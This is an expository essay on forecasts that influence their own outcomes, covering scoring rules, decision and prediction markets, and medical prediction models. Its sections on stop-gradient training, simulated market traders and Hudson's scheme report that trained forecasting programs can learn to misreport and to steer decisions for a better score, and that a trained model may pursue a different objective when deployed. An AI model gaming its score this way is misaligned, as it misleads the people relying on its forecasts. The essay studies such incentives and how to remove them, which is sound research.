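The expected squared error of a forecast has two parts. The first is the squared gap between the reported probability and the true one. The second comes from chance, and is 0.25 for a coin toss and zero for a certainty. A rain forecaster cannot change the second part, because the forecast does not affect the rain. Boeken and colleagues note that John McCarthy explicitly assumed in 1956 that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast can "influence the predicted event".

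### A false forecast with a better score

Suppose a newspaper publishes a probability p that a concert will sell out. A higher forecast makes people hurry to buy tickets, so the actual probability becomes 0.36 + 0.4p. The newspaper knows this and wants the best expected Brier score.

| Forecast | Resulting probability | Squared gap | Part due to chance | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.0036 | 0.2464 | 0.250 |
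| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.2400 | 0.240 |
| 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.0036 | 0.2304 | 0.234 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.0144 | 0.2176 | 0.232 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.0324 | 0.2016 | 0.234 |
| 1.0 | 0.76 | 0.0576 | 0.1824 | 0.240 |

The only self-consistent forecast is 60 per cent, which is honest in the sense that the newspaper would still believe it after publishing it. But the expected score is 0.36 − 0.32p + 0.2p², where lower is better, and this is lowest at p = 0.8. The newspaper therefore scores best by forecasting 80 per cent, even though the probability of a sell-out is then only 68 per cent. Even a forecast of 100 per cent scores as well as the honest 60 per cent, although the concert then fails to sell out almost a quarter of the time.

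### What the forecaster gains

Each increase in the forecast above 60 per cent makes the concert's outcome more certain, which lowers the part of the score due to chance. Moving the forecast from 60 to 61 per cent lowers that part by about 0.0008 and raises the squared gap by only about 0.00004. The gain is roughly proportional to the misreport and the penalty to its square, so a small misreport improves the score. By 80 per cent the penalty is growing as fast as the gain, so the newspaper raises its forecast no further.

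Treutlein, Hudson and colleagues, in *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, compare the forecaster to a trader. Suppose a trader holds 100 contracts that each pay $1 if the concert sells out. Buying one more for 61 cents raises the published price from 60 to 61 cents, which raises the probability of a sell-out from 60 to 60.4 per cent. The trader expects to lose 0.6 cents on the new contract but gain 0.4 cents on each of the other 100. The trader therefore expects to profit from buying at a price they know is too high, because the purchase raises the value of the contracts they already hold.

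The direction of the distortion depends on how people react. When forecasts are self-fulfilling, forecasters overstate probabilities above one half and understate those below it. When forecasts are self-defeating, exaggeration makes the event less certain, so the forecaster gains by moving the report toward one half. If the chance of a slump in the wheat price were 0.9 − 0.6p, where p is the forecast, the economist's highest-scoring report would be 54.5 per cent, and the chance of a slump would then be 57.3 per cent.

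The Brier score rewards certainty because it treats the two outcomes alike. A scorer could add a bonus of one point whenever the concert does not sell out. If the forecaster could not influence the event, this would be harmless, because points that depend only on the outcome do not change which report is best. Treutlein, Hudson and colleagues prove that for either outcome some proper scoring rule always favours the self-consistent forecast that makes that outcome most likely, and adding this bonus produces such a rule. The bonus also gives the newspaper a reason to keep people away. The newspaper's best report is then zero, and the concert sells out 36 per cent of the time.

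### How far the best report can be from the truth

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper scoring rule avoids the problem. A rule is strictly proper if the true probability is the only report with the best expected score when forecasts have no influence on the outcome. For any such rule and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is a response function for which that probability is the only self-consistent forecast, yet another report scores better. This can happen even if the response function has a slope below 1, so that people's responses dampen the forecast's errors.

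They also show that such cases are normal. For a smooth response function drawn at random from a broad family, the probability that the best-scoring report is both self-consistent and strictly between 0 and 1 is zero. Exceptions occur only if the response is exactly flat at that forecast or the forecaster has no stake in the outcome there, which under the Brier score happens only at 50 per cent. The original wheat example, with its self-consistent forecast of 50 per cent, is one of these exceptions, and the economist there has no reason to misreport.

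"Almost never exactly right" could still mean "nearly always close", so the size of the error matters more. For a yes-or-no question, the bound that Oesterheld and colleagues prove is

error ≤ influence × stake / steepness

- Influence is the slope of the response function, 0.4 for the concert.
- The stake is how much better the forecaster scores if the event happens than if it doesn't. After a forecast of 80 per cent, the newspaper's penalty is 0.04 if the concert sells out and 0.64 if it does not, so the stake is 0.6.
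- Steepness is how quickly the rule's penalty for a misreport becomes steeper as the misreport grows. For the Brier score this is 2 everywhere.

For the concert, the bound is 0.4 × 0.6 / 2 = 0.12, which equals the newspaper's error. With the Brier score, the bound simplifies to the influence times the distance between the report and one half, here 0.4 × 0.3. If the slope stays below 1, dividing this bound by one minus the slope gives a bound on the distance between the report and the self-consistent forecast. Here that is 0.12 / 0.6 = 0.2, which equals the actual distance.

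A forecaster with little influence therefore has little to gain from a false report. If the response has a slope of 0.05, the report with the best expected Brier score is at most 2.5 percentage points from the true probability. At a slope of 0.4, the limit is 20 points. The newspaper example would reach that limit if the chance of selling out were changed slightly, to 0.40 + 0.4p. The newspaper's best report would then be 100 per cent, and the concert would sell out 80 per cent of the time.

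When an event's probability rises in a straight line with the forecast, the largest possible error peaks at 25 percentage points, at a slope of one half. At steeper slopes, the highest-scoring report is generally 0 or 1, and the event's probability follows the forecast more closely as the slope rises. At a slope of 0.9, the error is at most 5 points, but only because the forecast nearly determines the outcome.

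The choice of score also affects the error. The logarithmic score, which developers use to train language models, is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Its penalty for being certain and wrong is unlimited, which discourages forecasts of 0 and 1. In the concert example, the best-scoring report is 73 per cent, while the true probability is 65 per cent. The largest errors under this score are about a fifth of the slope, compared with half the slope under the Brier score.

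Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts with five possible outcomes, using 1,000 randomly generated response functions, 948 of which their program could solve in time. They measured the error as the straight-line distance between the reported probabilities and the true ones. The average error was 0.10, equivalent to putting one outcome 7 points too high and another 7 points too low. A quarter of the errors were above 0.138 and a quarter below 0.042. Errors were larger when the forecast had more influence and when the self-consistent forecast was further from giving every outcome the same probability. The second factor mattered slightly more. Errors above 5 or 10 per cent were common among these random linear responses, but the simulation doesn't estimate how often real forecasters misreport, since real response functions may look quite different and real forecasters may not know theirs.

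### A repair that works for two outcomes

A scorer who already knew that 60 per cent was self-consistent could remove the newspaper's incentive to misreport with a penalty of 0.2 whenever the concert sold out. At a forecast of 60 per cent, this would cancel the newspaper's stake in whether the concert sells out, making 60 per cent the best report. But the scorer would have to know the self-consistent forecast to set the penalty, so a useful repair has to work for many response functions at once.

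The scorer cannot reduce the forecaster's influence, but can lower the bound by choosing a rule that makes the stake small compared with the steepness at every forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues use an exponential function, whose slope is always the same multiple of its value. If the stake is e^(40p), the steepness is 40e^(40p), and the error when the response function has a slope of 0.4 is at most 0.4 / 40, or one point. The newspaper's best report falls from 80 to 61.7 per cent, and the true probability is then 60.7 per cent. To choose the number 40, the scorer needs an upper limit on the forecaster's influence but doesn't need to know the response function.

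Under this rule, the penalty for a misreport depends heavily on the true probability. If a given misreport costs a forecaster one cent when the true probability is 25 per cent, the same misreport costs nearly $5 million when the true probability is 75 per cent. No employer would sign such a contract, and a machine-learning system trained on this rule would learn to forecast high probabilities well and neglect low ones. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with a similarly tight guarantee has this imbalance, which grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

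The exponential rule also means the forecaster always has an incentive to make the event more likely. In the earlier bank example, where forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent are self-consistent, the rule favours 90. Its mirror image favours 10, so a scorer who knows which outcome is better can choose the rule that favours it. The forecaster would then report almost truthfully but still prefer one outcome to the other.

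This repair does not work when there are three or more outcomes. On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster can misreport only by giving a probability that is too high or too low, and the scorer can penalize both errors steeply. With three candidates in an election, the forecaster can also shift probability between the second and third while leaving the first alone. Suppose a false forecast that the third candidate is catching up with the second makes the first more certain to win. To prevent such misreports, the scorer would need a penalty that outweighs the forecaster's gain from every possible shift, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no proper rule provides one. When the forecast has little influence on the outcome, the error that the scorer has to tolerate shrinks only in proportion to that influence.

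### Paying a fixed fee and fining false reports

A scorer who can catch false reports could punish them. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, models an expert who may face an audit, for example when an investigator obtains internal documents. The chance of failing the audit grows with the distance between the published forecast and the event's probability before publication. For the concert, that earlier probability is 60 per cent, because Chan's "drift" model moves the event's probability a fixed share of the way, here 40 per cent, from its original value towards the forecast.

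Fines reduce the exaggeration but don't eliminate it. Suppose the chance of failing an audit equals the squared distance between the report and the original probability, and the fine is in the same units as the Brier score. A fine of 1 lowers the newspaper's best report from 80 to 63.3 per cent, and a fine of 10 lowers it to 60.4. Chan proves that no fine, however large, makes the original probability the best report under any strictly proper rule, unless that probability is 0, one half or 1. Close to the honest report, the expected fine and the accuracy penalty both grow with the square of the misreport, while the gain grows in proportion to the misreport.

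Chan proposes paying the expert the same fee whatever the outcome, minus any fine for misreporting, so a false report can only reduce the expert's pay. The auditor, however, must judge how far a forecast is from the true probability. Chan concedes that this requires some knowledge of that probability, that a false forecast may look as plausible as an honest one, and that nobody has explained how to fine an algorithm. The method seems best suited to an institution that keeps records of how it produces its forecasts, such as a central bank whose staff run a model before the governor publishes a number. A fixed fee also gives the expert no reason to learn more about the event.

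More fundamentally, Chan's honest report may be wrong once people have read it. In Chan's "reversion" model, a confident forecast makes the result less certain, for example because a clear favourite's supporters stay at home. If a candidate originally had an 80 per cent chance of winning, publishing that figure lowers the chance to 69 per cent. The self-consistent forecast is 73 per cent, but the auditor would fine an expert for publishing it. An auditor could instead compare the published number with the expert's private estimate of the candidate's chance after publication. Every self-consistent forecast would then pass, so the expert would have no financial reason to prefer one over another.

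### Scoring only the gap

Boeken and colleagues first show that ordinary scores can reward a false report even when forecasts are conditional on the decision. Suppose a traffic jam has a 50 per cent chance under one road plan and a 25 per cent chance under another, regardless of the forecast. Officials choose the second plan only if the forecast for the first is at most 40 per cent and the forecast for the second is at least 40 per cent. A forecaster who reports the true probabilities gets the first plan and an expected Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. One who reports 40 per cent for both gets the second plan, where jams are easier to predict, and an expected score of 0.21. Both reported probabilities are false, including the one scored against the outcome. The false report would still score better on average if officials ignored the forecasts a third of the time and chose at random.

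No sensible official would follow that rule, but Boeken and colleagues want a score that works however people respond. Their impossibility theorem states that no ordinary score can do this if it sometimes rewards a wrong forecast of an easy event more than a correct forecast of a hard one, and useful scores do. The theorem holds even when the forecast can affect only which condition occurs, not the outcome under each condition. (A scorer who knows how officials will choose can sometimes do better.)

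Their remedy is to drop the part of the score that comes from chance and charge the forecaster only for the gap. The newspaper would then pay 0.0144 for a forecast of 80 per cent and nothing for 60. The obstacle is that one concert either sells out or doesn't, which does not reveal the probability. Two concerts are enough, if they have the same forecast and sell out independently with the same probability. For a pair, the method of Boeken and colleagues amounts to multiplying the two errors, each of which is the outcome (1 or 0) minus the forecast. After a forecast of 80 per cent, the penalty is

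- 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 if both sell out
- 0.2 × (−0.8) = −0.16 if one does
- (−0.8) × (−0.8) = 0.64 if neither does

For a forecast p and n cases, of which a share s happen, the penalty is (s − p)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1). If the forecast is 80 per cent and the true probability is 68 per cent, the penalty averages 0.0144, the square of the gap between them. If the forecast and the true probability are both 60 per cent, it averages zero. The scorer doesn't need to know how people respond to forecasts. A forecaster who cares only about the average payment will report truthfully even with two cases, although the payments vary so much that it would take about a thousand pairs to distinguish a forecast of 80 per cent from an honest one with any confidence.

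The two outcomes must be independent. If two concerts always sell out together, both errors are the same and their product is the Brier score, which fully restores the incentive to exaggerate. Two banks caught in the same panic would cause a similar problem. Conditional forecasts also require at least two outcomes for each condition that occurs, and forecasts for conditions that never occur still can't be scored.

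The gap between forecast probability and observed frequency is also an incomplete measure of skill. A scorer who pools all occasions with the same forecast would reward Brier's forecaster, who gave a 30 per cent chance of rain every time, as much as someone who can tell wet days from dry ones. To reward the better forecaster more, the scorer has to compare days on which the facts available beforehand were alike, and there may be few such days.

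All self-consistent forecasts have an expected penalty of zero, so in the bank example the forecaster can expect the same score from reporting 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The score no longer gives the forecaster a reason to favour a run or calm, but any outside interest, such as a bet against the bank's shares, can then determine which of the three it reports.

Another way to remove the chance part, which works for a single event, is to have a second forecaster see the newspaper's published number and make a sealed prediction of what will happen next. The scorer pays the newspaper according to the difference between the two Brier scores. After a published forecast of 80 per cent, a well-informed rival would predict 68 per cent and expect a score of 0.2176. The newspaper expects 0.232, so the difference is again 0.0144. This arrangement follows from the analysis of regret by Oesterheld and colleagues,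 who compare a forecaster with experts facing the same outcomes. It requires a rival who understands how the public reacts and does not collude with the newspaper. It also leaves the newspaper with an incentive to publish forecasts whose effects the rival is likely to misjudge.

### Training that ignores the forecast's influence

Developers of a forecasting system can keep the same scoring rule but change how the system learns from its score. Treutlein and Hudson explain how in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*. A machine-learning program usually improves in small steps. It calculates how the score would change if the forecast were slightly higher or lower, then moves the forecast in the direction that improves the score. The result depends on what the calculation holds fixed.

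Suppose the newspaper's program has been publishing 80 per cent and concerts have sold out 68 per cent of the time. If the program treats those outcomes as given, a lower forecast would have fitted them better, so it lowers its forecast until it reaches 60 per cent. If the calculation also includes the forecast's effect on ticket buyers, a forecast above 60 per cent scores better, and the program goes back up to 80. The program can be made to treat outcomes as given with a stop-gradient, an instruction to treat a quantity as constant when calculating the next step. Ordinary training on recorded outcomes has the same effect without such an instruction, because the program adjusts its forecast to fit something that has already happened.

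The trainer only needs to observe what happens after each forecast, and doesn't need an audit or a response function. But the trainer must control the learning process, so the method doesn't help someone who hires a human expert or buys a finished model. With small enough steps, training settles at self-consistent forecasts where the response has a slope below 1. Which of these it reaches depends on the first forecast and the details of the procedure, not on the score, so training can still end at the bank run. Treutlein and Hudson consider this arbitrary selection safer than letting a system choose an outcome for its own purposes, though they would prefer systems that predict only what they cannot influence.

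A model trained entirely on historical data gains nothing by influencing outcomes, because its forecasts cannot change the past. This training gives it no practice at manipulation, but does not guarantee how it will behave once its forecasts can affect outcomes. Treutlein and Hudson note that even a model with the right incentives in training may pursue a different objective in new situations.

Some common methods restore the incentive that a stop-gradient removes. A program that tries different forecasts and repeats those that scored best will settle on 80 per cent for the concert, because each forecast's score depends on how the public reacts to it. People can cause the same problem when they choose between systems. A developer who tests several versions of the newspaper's program and keeps the one with the best average score would discard the version that publishes 60 per cent and scores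 0.24. The developer would keep the version that publishes 80 per cent and scores 0.232, even if nobody had trained it to influence ticket buyers.

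## Markets that forecast what their participants can affect

A prediction market gathers forecasts by letting people trade contracts that pay, for example, $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 30 cents is roughly a forecast of 30 per cent. Traders profit by correcting a wrong price, so they have a reason to reveal what they know. They may also profit by influencing the result, which is easiest in a decision market, where the prices determine which action is taken.

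### Choosing between two developers

The economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets in 1999. The decision maker opens a market for each option, takes the option with the best forecast and cancels all trades in the other markets. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues imagine a project manager who wants to hire whichever of two developers, A and B, is more likely to finish on time. One market forecasts the chance that A will finish on time if hired, and the other does the same for B.

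Suppose the markets forecast a 60 per cent chance of finishing on time if the manager hires A and 80 per cent if the manager hires B, and an expert knows that the right figures are 70 and 80. The manager pays traders $10,000 times the amount by which they improve the Brier score, and charges them at the same rate if they worsen it. If the expert honestly raises A to 70, the manager hires B and cancels the market for A, so the expert earns nothing. If the expert also pushes B down to 65, the manager hires A, and the expert can expect to earn $100 for correcting A's forecast. The expert loses no money by lying about B, because the manager cancels that market, but the manager now has a 70 per cent chance of finishing on time instead of 80.

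In 2010, Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that no scoring rule makes honesty the best strategy for every trader if the decision maker always takes the option with the best forecast.

### Leaving some of the choice to chance

Chen and colleagues restore the incentive to forecast honestly by having the manager sometimes hire the developer with the worse forecast, say 5 per cent of the time. The manager then divides every payment by the probability of the choice made, so payments after the unlikely choice are 20 times as large. Correcting A's forecast now earns the expert $100 on average whichever developer is the favourite, because a smaller chance of payment comes with a proportionally larger payment. The expert therefore no longer gains by making A the favourite. Lowering B's forecast from 80 to 65 costs the expert $225 on average, because the manager may hire B and score the false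 forecast.

They also prove that every option must have some chance of being chosen, because nobody can score a forecast for an option the manager never chooses.

This method is expensive because the manager hires the worse-looking developer one time in 20, and it makes payments very uneven. An expert who honestly raises A's forecast from 60 to 70 per cent usually gets nothing, but if the manager hires A, the expert gains $14,000 if A is on time and loses $26,000 if A is late. The proof assumes that experts care only about their average payment, but many people would refuse such a gamble. The manager also risks large payouts, owing traders $72,000 if they lower A's forecast from 60 per cent to zero and A is then hired and late. Reducing the chance of hiring the worse-looking developer to 1 per cent raises that to $360,000, and the amount grows without limit as the chance approaches zero.

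Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, adds that people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad option at random. For example, a hospital is unlikely to give patients a treatment that every expert expects to harm them. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests paying instead for forecasts of something the decision maker will observe whatever they decide. The manager could set both developers a test task, pay for forecasts of the results and hire the developer forecast to do better. The manager then doesn't need to choose at random, but the method works only as well as the test predicts performance in the job.

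The impossibility theorem rules out a guarantee of honest forecasts, but a decision maker who ignores this problem may still choose well. Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, simulated decision markets with learning programs as traders. When the decision rule involved no randomness, the programs manipulated their forecasts, yet the decisions were often surprisingly good.

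### Paying experts a share of the result

The manager can instead give the expert a stake in the project. An expert who will receive 1 per cent of the profits wants the manager to hire B, because B is better for both of them. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* shows that the manager can also learn how good the recommended option is by selling shares at rising prices.

Suppose each share pays $1 if the project finishes on time. The first share costs half a cent, the next 1.5 cents, the next 2.5 cents and so on. An expert who recommends B values each share at 80 cents and therefore buys 80 of them, paying $32 and expecting $64 back. With A, the expert would buy 70 shares for $24.50 and expect $49 back. The expected profit is $32 with B and $24.50 with A, so the expert recommends B. Buying 80 shares also shows that the expert puts the chance of finishing on time at 80 per cent.

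Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the manager can't reward honesty about much else. A scheme that also paid for accurate forecasts of how variable the profits will be, for example, would tempt experts to recommend options with predictable results. Experts also can't be allowed to profit if the project fails, so a market built this way can't allow short-selling, a bet that the price will fall. Ordinary markets rely on such bets to correct prices that are too high. The manager's scheme also gives experts an expected profit even when their information turns out to be useless.

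If the expert receives only a fixed share of the result, any forecast that gets B hired pays equally well, whether it gives B a 75 or 99 per cent chance of finishing on time. Boeken and colleagues fix this by adding a small bonus for accuracy about the chosen option. Suppose the manager pays the expert $1,000 if the project is on time, and knows that the developers' chances differ by more than five percentage points. Recommending the worse developer then costs the expert more than $50 on average, so a bonus of at most $50 can't make that recommendation worthwhile. But the manager has to know the minimum gap in advance.

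These schemes also require the decision maker to put a value on every outcome. That is fairly easy for a company that wants profit, but much harder for a government choosing between school policies.

### Two forecasters who compete

Hudson's scheme doesn't require such a valuation. The manager asks two forecasters about both developers, hires one developer, and pays each forecaster their own accuracy score for that developer minus the other forecaster's score. If one developer's work is easier to predict, hiring that developer improves both scores equally and leaves the difference unchanged, so neither forecaster gains by steering the manager towards that developer.

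When the forecasts for a developer conflict, the manager can use the more favourable one. If one forecaster falsely puts B at 65 per cent and the other honestly says 80, the manager uses the 80 and hires B. At the same rate of pay as before, the liar can expect to lose $225 to the rival. If one forecaster falsely puts A at 90 per cent, the manager hires A, and a rival who said 70 can expect to win $400. Hudson proves that whenever neither forecaster can gain by changing their report, the manager chooses the best option and receives honest forecasts for it.

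The proof assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities, but people usually consult several experts because each knows something different. Honest forecasters also earn nothing on average, so human experts would need a separate fee. Hudson tested the scheme on programs in a simple simulated environment. Programs trained with it did not learn to steer the decision, and programs that already steered it unlearned the habit faster than when Hudson only removed the incentive to steer. The scheme therefore looks more promising for training AI forecasters than for running a market among people.

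### When someone can settle the contract

Ordinary prediction markets don't make decisions, but the people they are about can sometimes decide the outcome. At the end of an earnings call in October 2025, Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, read out the words Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3. People had bet on whether anyone would say them during the call.

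A speaker can do this without betting, but a bet supplies a motive. Suppose a contract on the word "blockchain" trades at 30 cents, and an executive can secretly trade 10,000 contracts at that price. Buying them and saying the word earns $7,000, while betting against the word and avoiding it earns only $3,000. At a price of 70 cents, avoiding the word earns more. The executive therefore earns the most by causing whichever outcome the price implies is less likely, so any price other than 50 cents makes the wrong outcome look more likely. This is the same mechanism as Harel's vicious reaction, except that the executive's motive is money.

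Most events are harder to change. *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets* (Di, Dimitrov and He, 2019) models a market in which two traders can each influence the event, possibly at a cost. A trader who holds 10,000 contracts that each pay $1 if the event happens gains $100 for each percentage point they add to its probability. That gives them ample reason to say a particular word but little reason to bribe a referee, and almost no reason to vote, because one vote hardly changes the probability.

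### Inside knowledge, price manipulation and interference

An assistant who has read the executive's script and buys the contract at 30 cents is trading on inside knowledge. The purchase moves the price towards the right answer without affecting the call. This helps anyone who uses the price as a forecast, but the people who sold lose money.

Manipulating the price to influence other people usually makes the forecast worse. A donor might buy a candidate's contracts to push the price from 40 to 55 cents, hoping that a candidate who seems to be winning will attract volunteers. Unless enough people respond, the donor has overpaid, and other traders can profit by selling until the price comes back down. Chen and colleagues note that someone who trades several times can also mislead other traders with a false forecast and then profit from their mistakes.

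Interference changes the event, as Armstrong did, and can make a sound price wrong even when no trade is suspicious. The three often occur together. For example, a candidate who secretly plans to withdraw knows the result, can bet on it and will bring it about.

In the United States, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates exchanges that list such contracts. According to Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts*, the agency said in February 2026 that it could police practices including misuse of confidential information in breach of a duty, prearranged trades, disruptive trading, fraud and manipulation. Willkie's *CFTC Issues Prediction Markets Enforcement Advisory* (2026) reports that the statement followed two disciplinary cases at the exchange Kalshi involving fraud and the misuse of nonpublic information. In one, a political candidate had bet on their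 own candidacy, and in the other, an editor for a YouTube channel had traded contracts about the channel.

*Don't mention the rules* (Haque, 2026) argues that the CFTC must redefine insider trading before it can regulate these markets effectively. The reference to a duty may be one difficulty, because an assistant who trades on an employer's script has betrayed the employer, but a celebrity who bets on their own next remark has not obviously misused anyone else's information. Industry executives clashed in August over how regulators should police insider trading and manipulation, according to PYMNTS's *CFTC Roundtable Exposes Regulatory Rift Over Prediction-Market Risks* (2026).

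Regulators can also act before trading starts, because exchanges may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". In March 2026, as InGame reported, CFTC staff warned that contracts based on the actions of one person or a small group might fail this test. *CFTC Staff Say Mention Markets Are Presumptively Open to Manipulation* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that staff went further in September by presuming that contracts on whether someone will say a word or attend an event are open to manipulation. Staff did not ban these contracts, but they expect stronger evidence from an exchange that wants to list one. The presumption suits the Coinbase case better than a rule against insider trading, since nobody has to prove that the speaker placed a bet.

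A bet on terrorism, assassination or war could reward someone for causing deaths, which is a greater worry than an inaccurate forecast. US law singles out event contracts on activities like these. Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026) reports that the CFTC approved a new rule on these contracts on 4 December.

### Do the odds themselves change results?

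The Coinbase case shows that a market's existence can change the event it forecasts. It doesn't show that the market's prices can, because Armstrong could have read out the same words whether the contracts were trading at 20 cents or 80.

Evidence on whether betting odds affect voting is mostly indirect. Voters may read a market price as a candidate's chance of winning, so lopsided odds might discourage them from voting, as lopsided forecasts did in Westwood and colleagues' voting game. But the players in that game never saw betting odds. FiveThirtyEight's election-night mistake in 2018 suggests only that a forecast can move a market, and it came too late to change how people had voted.

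To test directly whether market odds affect turnout, researchers could show the odds to some electorates but not to similar ones, and compare turnout. They could also buy or sell contracts at random in many small markets and check whether the events followed the prices, though this might break the rules against manipulation. If events usually turn out as the odds suggested, that doesn't show the odds influenced them, because accurate odds would match the results even if nobody had seen them.

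## Judging a forecast after people have acted on it

Published forecasts, like market prices, are hard to evaluate by their track record, because once people have acted on a forecast, nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

Suppose a river authority announces a 70 per cent chance that a town will flood this winter. The town raises its flood wall, which cuts the chance to 20 per cent. The forecast's expected squared error, where lower is better, is (0.7 − 0.2)² + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.41. If the town had ignored the warning, the expected error would have been 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The authority gets a worse score because the town acted on its warning, so an evaluator who ranks forecasters by this score will favour those whose warnings people ignore.

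### Heeded warnings and false alarms

If the winter passes without a flood, some residents will say that the wall saved the town and others will say that the authority exaggerated the risk. Suppose a critic believes that the chance of a flood was 20 per cent all along and that the wall made no difference. The authority also puts the chance at 20 per cent once the wall is up, so a winter without a flood doesn't favour either view. Even a hundred winters behind the wall would not settle the argument, because both sides would expect about 20 floods.

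Measuring the river's height each winter would help show whether the authority or the critic is right. If the authority is right, the river will rise above the old wall in about 70 winters out of 100, and the new wall will hold it back in 50 of them. If the critic is right, it will rise that high in only about 20. Flood records from towns on the same river that did not raise their walls would provide similar evidence.

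The year-2000 computer problem arose because many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year and would mistake 2000 for 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and few serious failures followed. Two kinds of evidence show that the problem was real. Engineers who set computer clocks forward before the date had seen unrepaired programs fail. There was also an error that was missed in a hospital computer in Sheffield, England, which miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome.

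Italy, Russia and South Korea spent much less on Y2K repairs and also had few serious failures. The comparison is imperfect because these countries could use software that companies elsewhere had already repaired, and some depended less on computers. The fault was real, and repairing critical systems was sensible, but some of the spending was probably unnecessary. If most unrepaired systems had been about to fail disastrously, the countries that did less should have had far more trouble.

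Early Covid-19 projections are harder to judge. In March 2020, a team at Imperial College London projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if neither the government nor individuals responded to the epidemic. Far fewer people died in the first wave, but both did respond. On the same assumption, the team projected 2.2 million deaths in the United States. The country had recorded a million by mid-2022 despite distancing and vaccines, which suggests that the projection was at least the right order of magnitude. Critics point to Sweden, which never ordered a general lockdown and also had far fewer deaths than such projections implied. But Swedes did change their behaviour, as Americans did before most orders took effect.

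Sweden is therefore only weak evidence that the virus was less dangerous than the modellers thought. Even without a projection, many people would have taken precautions because they saw others dying. The gap between 510,000 and the actual number of deaths is the combined effect of everything people did, and the projection caused only part of it.

### A harmful model that looks accurate

A forecast can also cause harm and appear more accurate as a result. Boeken and colleagues note that a correct forecast need not lead to a desirable outcome, and cite work on medical prediction by van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025). *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* describes a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. It treats only those whom a model expects to live longest, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing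 tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients who would have benefited most.

Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. While doctors treat everyone, 80 patients in the first group and 40 in the second survive for six months. The model learns these rates. Doctors then stop treating the second group, and 30 more of its patients die, leaving only 10 survivors.

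Medical researchers often judge a model by its discrimination, meaning how well it ranks patients. The usual measure is the AUC, or "area under the curve". It is the probability that the model predicted a better outcome for a randomly chosen survivor than for a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1.

| | Doctors treat everyone | Doctors treat only slow-growing tumours |
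|---|---|---|
| Survivors and deaths | 120 and 80 | 90 and 110 |
| Possible pairs | 9,600 | 9,900 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | 4,800 | 7,200 |
| Tied pairs | 4,000 | 2,500 |
| AUC | 0.71 | 0.85 |

The AUC rises because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart, which makes the patients easier to rank. The Brier score also improves, from 0.20 to 0.17. A hospital that monitored only these two measures would conclude that the model had improved.

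Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that the AUC cannot fall in a case like this if the treatment helps both groups or has no effect on one of them. The more the treatment was helping the patients who lose it, the more the AUC rises. This holds however accurate the model was on past patients, so a successful validation study before the model's release does not protect against it.

The opposite mistake is to withdraw a model that helps. Suppose a model identifies 100 patients with a 40 per cent risk of a heart attack and 100 with a 10 per cent risk, none of whom are being treated. Doctors start treating the first group, and its risk drops to 15 per cent. There are 25 fewer heart attacks, but the AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.56 because the two groups' risks are now closer together.

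Whether a change in the AUC is good news depends on whom doctors treat now and whom they treated before:

| Doctors now treat only patients with | Before, they treated | If the AUC rises, the model was | If the AUC falls, the model was |
|---|---|---|---|
| a good predicted outcome | everyone | harmful | beneficial |
| a good predicted outcome | nobody | beneficial | harmful |
| a high predicted risk | everyone | beneficial | harmful |
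| a high predicted risk | nobody | harmful | beneficial |

This works because only one group's treatment changes, so the AUC shows whether that group did better or worse. The proofs assume two groups of patients, a past policy of treating everyone or nobody, and the same mix of patients before and after, conditions that real hospitals rarely meet. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the table only for checking whether a model that a hospital adopted without proper evaluation may have done harm.

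The study used simulated patients, so it doesn't show how common harmful models with a stable or rising AUC are. In the simulations, such models appeared without extreme treatment effects, and the AUC of some rose by more than 0.1. Guidance from US and European medicines regulators nevertheless focuses mainly on monitoring predictive performance, according to the study.

### Models that stay calibrated

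Checking calibration would have revealed the cancer model's error, since it predicted that 40 per cent of the second group would survive and only 10 per cent did. But a model can also pass this check without helping patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both on past data and after doctors start using it, it has not changed any patient group's outcomes.

Suppose a model gives a group of patients a 40 per cent chance of survival, and this is accurate both on past data and after doctors start using the model. Then 40 per cent of the group survived under the old treatment policy and 40 per cent survive under the new one, so either doctors treat the group as before or the change in treatment makes no difference to survival. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions, although it could still help patients plan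 their lives.

Self-consistent forecasts can still be useful. The wheat economist's forecast of a 50 per cent chance of a slump is right after publication, but it would have been wrong if kept private, because the chance would then have been 80 per cent. It would fail the test on past data, and it changes what growers do.

Routine updating can hide the harm. If the hospital refits its cancer model to the new data, the model will predict survival rates of 80 and 10 per cent. Doctors will go on withholding treatment from the second group, and the new model will be perfectly calibrated both before and after its release. The new model changes nothing compared with the previous year's practice, so the theorem holds. But 30 more patients in every 200 now die than before the hospital had any model, and a comparison that starts with last year's data will miss these extra deaths.

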